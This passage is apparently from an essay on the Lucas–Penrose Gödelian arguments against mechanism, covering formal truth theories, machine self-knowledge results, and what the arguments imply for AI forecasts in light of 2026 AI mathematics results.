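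Koellner shows that DTK proves Gödel's disjunction, but that Penrose's second argument is invalid in it. If DTK is right about arithmetic, it can neither prove nor refute that some machine matches the mind on arithmetic, and it can neither prove nor refute that absolutely unsolvable arithmetical problems exist. These results still hold when Koellner strengthens the principles about absolute provability, and he gives reasons to expect the same from other plausible theories of truth. They show that an opponent of mechanism needs a further premise, but not that the mind is a machine.

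Koellner objected that two steps of Penrose's argument apply the rules for truth and knowledge to sentences that are not determinate. Corradini and Galvan (2022), in *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, reply that both steps are legitimate if the sentences are read as being about arithmetic alone. They conclude only that if a formal system matches the mind on arithmetic, the mind knows some truth outside arithmetic that the system does not prove, which is weaker than Penrose's conclusion.

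That truth is stated in the vocabulary of truth and knowledge that DTK adds to arithmetic, so the result does not identify any mathematics that people can do and machines cannot. In *A Note on Gödel’s First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, Corradini and Galvan (2024) stress that a difference between people and machines does not make people superior, and that a machine might prove arithmetical statements that people cannot. They add that people could not then know that the machine was consistent. But their proof assumes that a consistent system proves only truths of arithmetic, which is false in general. PA plus the negation of Con(PA) is a counterexample. The assumption does hold for P-sentences, so their claim stands if the machine can prove P-sentences that people cannot.

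Stern did find one consistent argument against mechanism, which he sets out briefly in *Proving that the Mind Is Not a Machine?* (2018). It uses KF, a theory of truth that some philosophers accept as the solution to the liar paradox. Let λ be the liar sentence. In KF, "λ or not λ" is not true, although every system that uses classical logic proves it. If the mind proves only truths, it does not prove "λ or not λ", so no such system proves exactly what the mind proves.

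Stern finds this unconvincing because it relies on a pathological feature of KF, which proves some sentences that it also proves are not true. The argument also doesn't involve incompleteness, and it would not help Lucas or Penrose, since the machine proves something the mind does not. In *关于心灵、机器与真理的模态论证*, a Chinese paper on modal arguments about mind, machine and truth, 薄 (2023) argues that two attempts by Stern to refute mechanism fail because the notion of absolute provability is unclear. The more recent theories of truth in *On Classical Determinate Truth* (Castaldo and Nicolai, 2025) use classical logic both for what they prove and for what they prove to be true, so they avoid the mismatch that Stern exploited.

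### Knowing that one is some machine

An idealized mathematician can also ask how much it could know about being a machine. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* examines this in a simpler system, EAT, whose grammar does not allow the paradoxical sentences. EAT describes a knower that knows every truth of elementary logic, including those with more symbols than the observable universe has particles. It also knows the consequences of whatever it knows, knows only truths, and knows that it knows them. Koellner chose these assumptions to be as generous as possible to the opponents of mechanism.

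| Thesis | Is it consistent with EAT? | Who proved this |
|---|---|---|
| Some machine matches the knower | Yes | William Reinhardt |
| The knower knows that some machine matches it | Yes | Timothy Carlson |
| There is a particular machine that the knower knows to match it | No | William Reinhardt |

So the knower can consistently know that it is a machine, as long as it does not know which machine it is. This makes Benacerraf's suggestion precise.

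EAT rules out the position of Penrose's robots, which know the procedure that produced them and are also certain of their own soundness. They could give up either one. Carlson's knower is certain that it is truthful and knows that it has some program, but not which one. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011) proves that a machine can instead know its own program but not know that it is truthful. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) describes the aim as a machine that is in fact truthful. A robot could therefore know which program it runs and be right in everything it claims to know, provided it did not claim to know that it was always right.

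## What the arguments would imply for AI forecasts

If Lucas or Penrose is right, no computer equals a human mind in every respect. But forecasters usually ask what computers will be able to do, and by when. A machine that forever lacked one human ability might still do almost all the work that people do. Gödel's theorem also puts no limit on any finite list of tasks, since for every finite list of questions with definite answers, a program could get them all right by having the answers stored in it. The arguments therefore affect a forecast only through the further claims Lucas and Penrose make about behaviour, which differ a great deal.

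### What Lucas allows machines to do

Lucas wrote in 1961 that people can, or one day will, build machines that reproduce pieces of mind-like behaviour and even outdo human minds at them. He denied only that a single machine could reproduce *every* piece. He considered these claims consistent, just as there is always a greater whole number but no whole number greater than all the others.

If Lucas is right, that does not undermine forecasts about specific tasks, such as translating a novel or proving a given conjecture. He accepted that a machine can even produce the Gödel sentence of another particular machine.

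Turing had compared minds to a pile of fissile material, which does little below a critical size and a great deal above it. In reply, Lucas agreed that a sufficiently complex artefact might stop being predictable, even in principle, and "begin to have a mind of its own". People could then bring new minds into the world either by having children or by building very complicated systems of valves and relays. But he would no longer call such an artefact a machine, because by "machine" he meant something whose operation we can understand from the operation of its parts, each of which either does something fixed or chooses at random among fixed options.

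This concession does not cover today's AI systems. Nobody can predict in practice what a large neural network will write, but the computer running it follows a program, with random numbers at some steps, so it is still a machine in Lucas's sense, whatever its size. If such a network did everything a mind can do, Lucas could not save his thesis by denying that it was a machine. The concession does cover an artefact that works on other principles, but a forecaster would presumably count an artificial mind of that kind as AGI whatever Lucas called it.

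Lucas cared more about free will than about engineering. He thought refuting mechanism removed perhaps the strongest argument against human freedom. He expected scientists to keep building mechanical models of the mind and to learn from them.

### Penrose's four positions

Penrose makes claims about what computers will fail to do. In *Shadows of the Mind* he sorts opinions about computers and consciousness into four positions.

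| Position | What produces conscious awareness | Could a computer imitate a conscious person's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Carrying out the right computation | Yes, and it would be conscious |
| B | The physical action of the brain, which a computer can simulate without becoming conscious | Yes, but it would not be conscious |
| C | The physical action of the brain, which no computer can even simulate properly | Not completely |
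| D | Nothing that science can explain, in physical or computational terms | The position leaves this open |

Penrose holds C. For a forecaster, the important difference is between B and C. B allows a computer to do everything a person does without experiencing anything, whereas C says that the brain does something no program can reproduce. Because this affects what people say and do, under C a computer must sooner or later behave differently from a person. The Gödel argument, if it works, leads to C, because it concludes that people can establish that some computation never halts in cases where a given program cannot, and this is a difference in outward behavior.

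The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in a commentary on the book, argued that computability could make no visible difference, because everything a person says and does in a lifetime is finite and some program would produce exactly that output. Penrose replied that by the same reasoning no one could learn physics by observation, since a large enough computer could also store every recorded position of the planets. He added that a program storing answers to every possible question and follow-up would have to be exponentially larger than the person it imitated, and that whoever stored the answers would need to understand the subject.

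Penrose is right that nobody could build a program that looks up its answers in a table of all possible conversations. But his reply is about how large programs must be and how people find them, and Gödel's theorem settles neither question. There are also options besides human understanding and a table of stored answers. A language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, answers questions nobody anticipated and is vastly smaller than such a table. It is disputed whether the model understands anything, but it does not work in the way Penrose ruled out.

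Penrose also granted that no single experiment could show directly that the physical world behaves non-computably. Physicists would have to find a new theory uniting quantum and everyday physics, test it in other respects, and then work out that it was non-computable. He admitted in 1996 that nobody had discovered this theory. In *Shadows of the Mind*, he allows that people might one day build an intelligent device that uses the same physics as the brain. So even position C rules out only AGI that runs on ordinary computers.

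### Predictions about conversation and chess

In his 1996 reply, Penrose expected that a computer without genuine understanding would in most cases "eventually be found out, when subjected to sensitive enough questioning". His book includes an imaginary dialogue in which a robot talks fluently with its maker about logic, but he explained in the reply that he had assumed this fluency only to derive a contradiction. He did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could hold such an easy, intelligent-sounding conversation.

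The second prediction was wrong. Language models now hold such conversations with a great many people every day, including ones about Gödel's theorem.

The first is harder to judge, because "eventually" and "sensitive enough" set no limit. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tested it in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each questioner held two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a program, and then decided which was the person. Questioners chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular kind of human character, more often than they chose the real person. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time, so they were not just guessing.

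Five minutes with ordinary questioners is a weak test of what Penrose had in mind, and an expert with a whole day might be better at identifying the program. But the expert might recognize it because it knows too much or answers too quickly, which would not show that it lacks understanding. The prediction holds only if there are questions that people can answer and computers cannot, and such questions have become much harder to find.

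In March 2017 the newly founded Penrose Institute published what it took to be one, a chess position designed to defeat a computer while remaining solvable for people. It planned to scan the brains of some of those who solved it. White has a king and four pawns. Black is ahead by a queen, two rooks, three bishops and a pawn. ChessBase (2017), a chess news site, gave the position to two chess programs. Fritz 13 put Black ahead by 31.72 pawns and Houdini 5.01 by 24.91. Either score would normally mean Black is winning easily.

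Yet White can draw easily. Black can move only the bishops, which all stand on dark squares. White moves the king around, mainly on light squares, and never captures a rook or moves the pawn on c6. Black cannot make progress, and after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, White can claim a draw.

The programs misjudge the position but would not necessarily lose it. Frederic Friedel, who wrote the ChessBase article, expected them to hold the draw easily as White, although he had not tested older programs that might wrongly take a rook. He thought a study he had published in 1992 was a much better test, because White must give up even more material to draw, and programs choose the wrong move and lose.

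Neither position has much to do with Gödel. Chess is a finite game, so a computer with enough time and memory could solve it completely. When Friedel removed two of Black's bishops, Fritz 13 found the draw in seconds, which suggests that the number of possible bishop moves had been the obstacle. People see the draw through a short argument about which pieces can move, and a programmer could give a chess program the same argument.

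### Predictions about mathematics

Mathematics is the fairest test because Penrose's argument applies to it directly. He held that reliable judgements about P-sentences require an understanding that no computation can supply. His dialogue features a robot slightly better at mathematics than any human, which he presented as something AI methods could never produce.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers containing what its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes as a broad range of new results from an internal model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in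 Lean* (2026) explains. Because of a sign error, OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers that had no Lean code.

Lean code confirms only the theorem it states, which may not be the paper's main theorem. According to a passage from the Xena post, quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), around 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code have this problem, which leaves about 250 without it. One of the affected papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, which the Xena post still describes as an impressive achievement.

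On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes him as saying he found it "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model. The proof takes up more than 250,000 pages, or 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several separate programs had checked the proof.

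The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a P-sentence, because one can write a program that searches the whole numbers for a counterexample and never halts exactly if the hypothesis is true. So a computer has helped to establish one of the most famous P-sentences, the kind of truth that Penrose thought showed human understanding.

A defender of Penrose can correctly reply that a human mathematician worked on the Riemann proof, and that the models learned from mathematics written by people. The first point does not apply in the same way to the 722 papers, which OpenAI's model produced in bulk. The models' reliance on human writing may matter to someone who wants to know what understanding is, but it makes little difference to a forecast. If a program can learn enough from that writing to prove theorems no human had managed to prove, it has the ability the forecaster was asking about.

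### Why the claim of principle survives

None of this shows that the mind is a machine. Penrose's claim in principle concerns the infinite collection of P-sentences that an idealized mathematician could establish, and computers could prove any finite number of them without matching the whole collection. He and Lucas always had to allow that a computer might prove the Riemann hypothesis, because a computer that lists a formal system's theorems will eventually reach any theorem that has a proof in that system. The search would take absurdly long, and Penrose's prediction also assumed that a computer without understanding has no practical way to shorten it. The results of 2026 refute that assumption, unless one says that the programs do understand.

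Gödel sentences rarely get in the way of mathematical work. A mathematician who works on prime numbers or fluids does not need a statement about proofs in one particular system, and the standard axioms of set theory are more than strong enough to prove the great majority of theorems that mathematicians care about.

There are exceptions, but they do not give people an advantage over computers. Goodstein's theorem, for example, states that a certain simple process on whole numbers always ends at zero. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove this, but set theory can. To prove the theorem, a mathematician uses the stronger axioms, and a computer can use them too.

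Gödel's limit did apply to one part of the check of the Riemann proof. Lean had a soundness bug earlier in the year, and some people worried that its logic might have other flaws that could let a false proof through. Two of the checking programs therefore come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. By Gödel's second theorem, Lean's logic cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so this guarantee has to rest on something else, and the communities describe it as relative to set theory. Mathematicians accepted this further assumption and carried on. Anyone who doubts set theory may doubt the guarantee, whether a person or a computer does the reasoning.

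### The argument in current debates about AGI

Some sceptics still use Penrose's argument to explain the failures of AI. J. Mark Bishop's *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* (2020) combines it with John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following rules for handling symbols they don't understand. Bishop concludes that computers cannot understand anything, and that this is why AI systems make mistakes.

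The two arguments support different forecasts. The person in Searle's room gives good answers without understanding, as in position B, so a sceptic who relies on Searle has no grounds for predicting that machines will fail. Penrose's argument requires the lack of understanding to show in behaviour, as in position C. Sceptics who rely on it therefore have to say where machines will fail.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, thinks Penrose was simply wrong about what AI could do. He writes that current systems outperform most people at most intellectual tasks defined well enough to judge, and that nobody had to build self-reference into them for this. They learned to discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem as a by-product of the same training that taught them to discuss plate tectonics. He compares this to ordinary computers, which can run programs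 that take their own code as input without a special part for it.

This counts more against Hofstadter, who linked intelligence to self-reference in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, than against Penrose. Penrose claimed that no program could have the ability at all, not that engineers had left out a component for self-reference, and the systems' performance is better evidence against that claim. Aaronson notes that mathematicians mostly use self-reference to prove that something is impossible, such as a complete and sound proof system for arithmetic. A builder can stay within such a limit without thinking about it.

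Aaronson writes that, for all anyone knows, Penrose could be right that consciousness depends on exotic physics that brains can use and digital computers cannot. This is a much safer claim than the one about what computers can do, and the Penrose Institute itself set out to understand human consciousness through physics. Penrose has always tied consciousness to ability, since he holds that intelligence requires understanding and that understanding requires awareness. With those definitions, one can insist that a computer that proves a great theorem is not intelligent, but calling it unintelligent then doesn't help predict what it will do next. Someone who accepts everything that computers have done and denies only that they are conscious has moved from position C to position B, and B gives a forecaster no reason to expect less of them.

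### How much should a forecast change?

A forecaster may not want to dismiss the arguments altogether. The numbers in the following calculation are only an illustration. Suppose there is a 5% chance that some version of the argument is sound. Suppose also that, if it is sound, there is a 20% chance that the missing ability matters for the work in the forecast, so that without it computers will never do that work. Then

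0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01,

and the forecast should fall by about one part in a hundred. Someone who had given a 60% chance that computers will do the work by a certain date would now say 59.4%.

The second number depends on what the forecast is about. If AGI means a machine that matches people in every cognitive respect, a sound argument would by definition rule it out on ordinary computers, so the second number is 100% and the forecast falls by a twentieth. If the forecast is about writing software or proving theorems that mathematicians care about, 20% now looks too high, because computers already do a lot of both. The results of 2026 should therefore lower the second number much more than the first, which depends on whether the logic is right.

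The reduction is almost the same whatever the forecast's date. Most reasons for doubting a forecast, such as a shortage of chips or money, matter less as the deadline moves away. If the Gödel argument is sound and the missing ability matters, extra time does not make success more likely unless somebody learns to build devices that use the physics Penrose is looking for. With the numbers above, even a forecaster otherwise certain that ordinary computers would eventually do the work should assign that outcome a probability of at most 99%.
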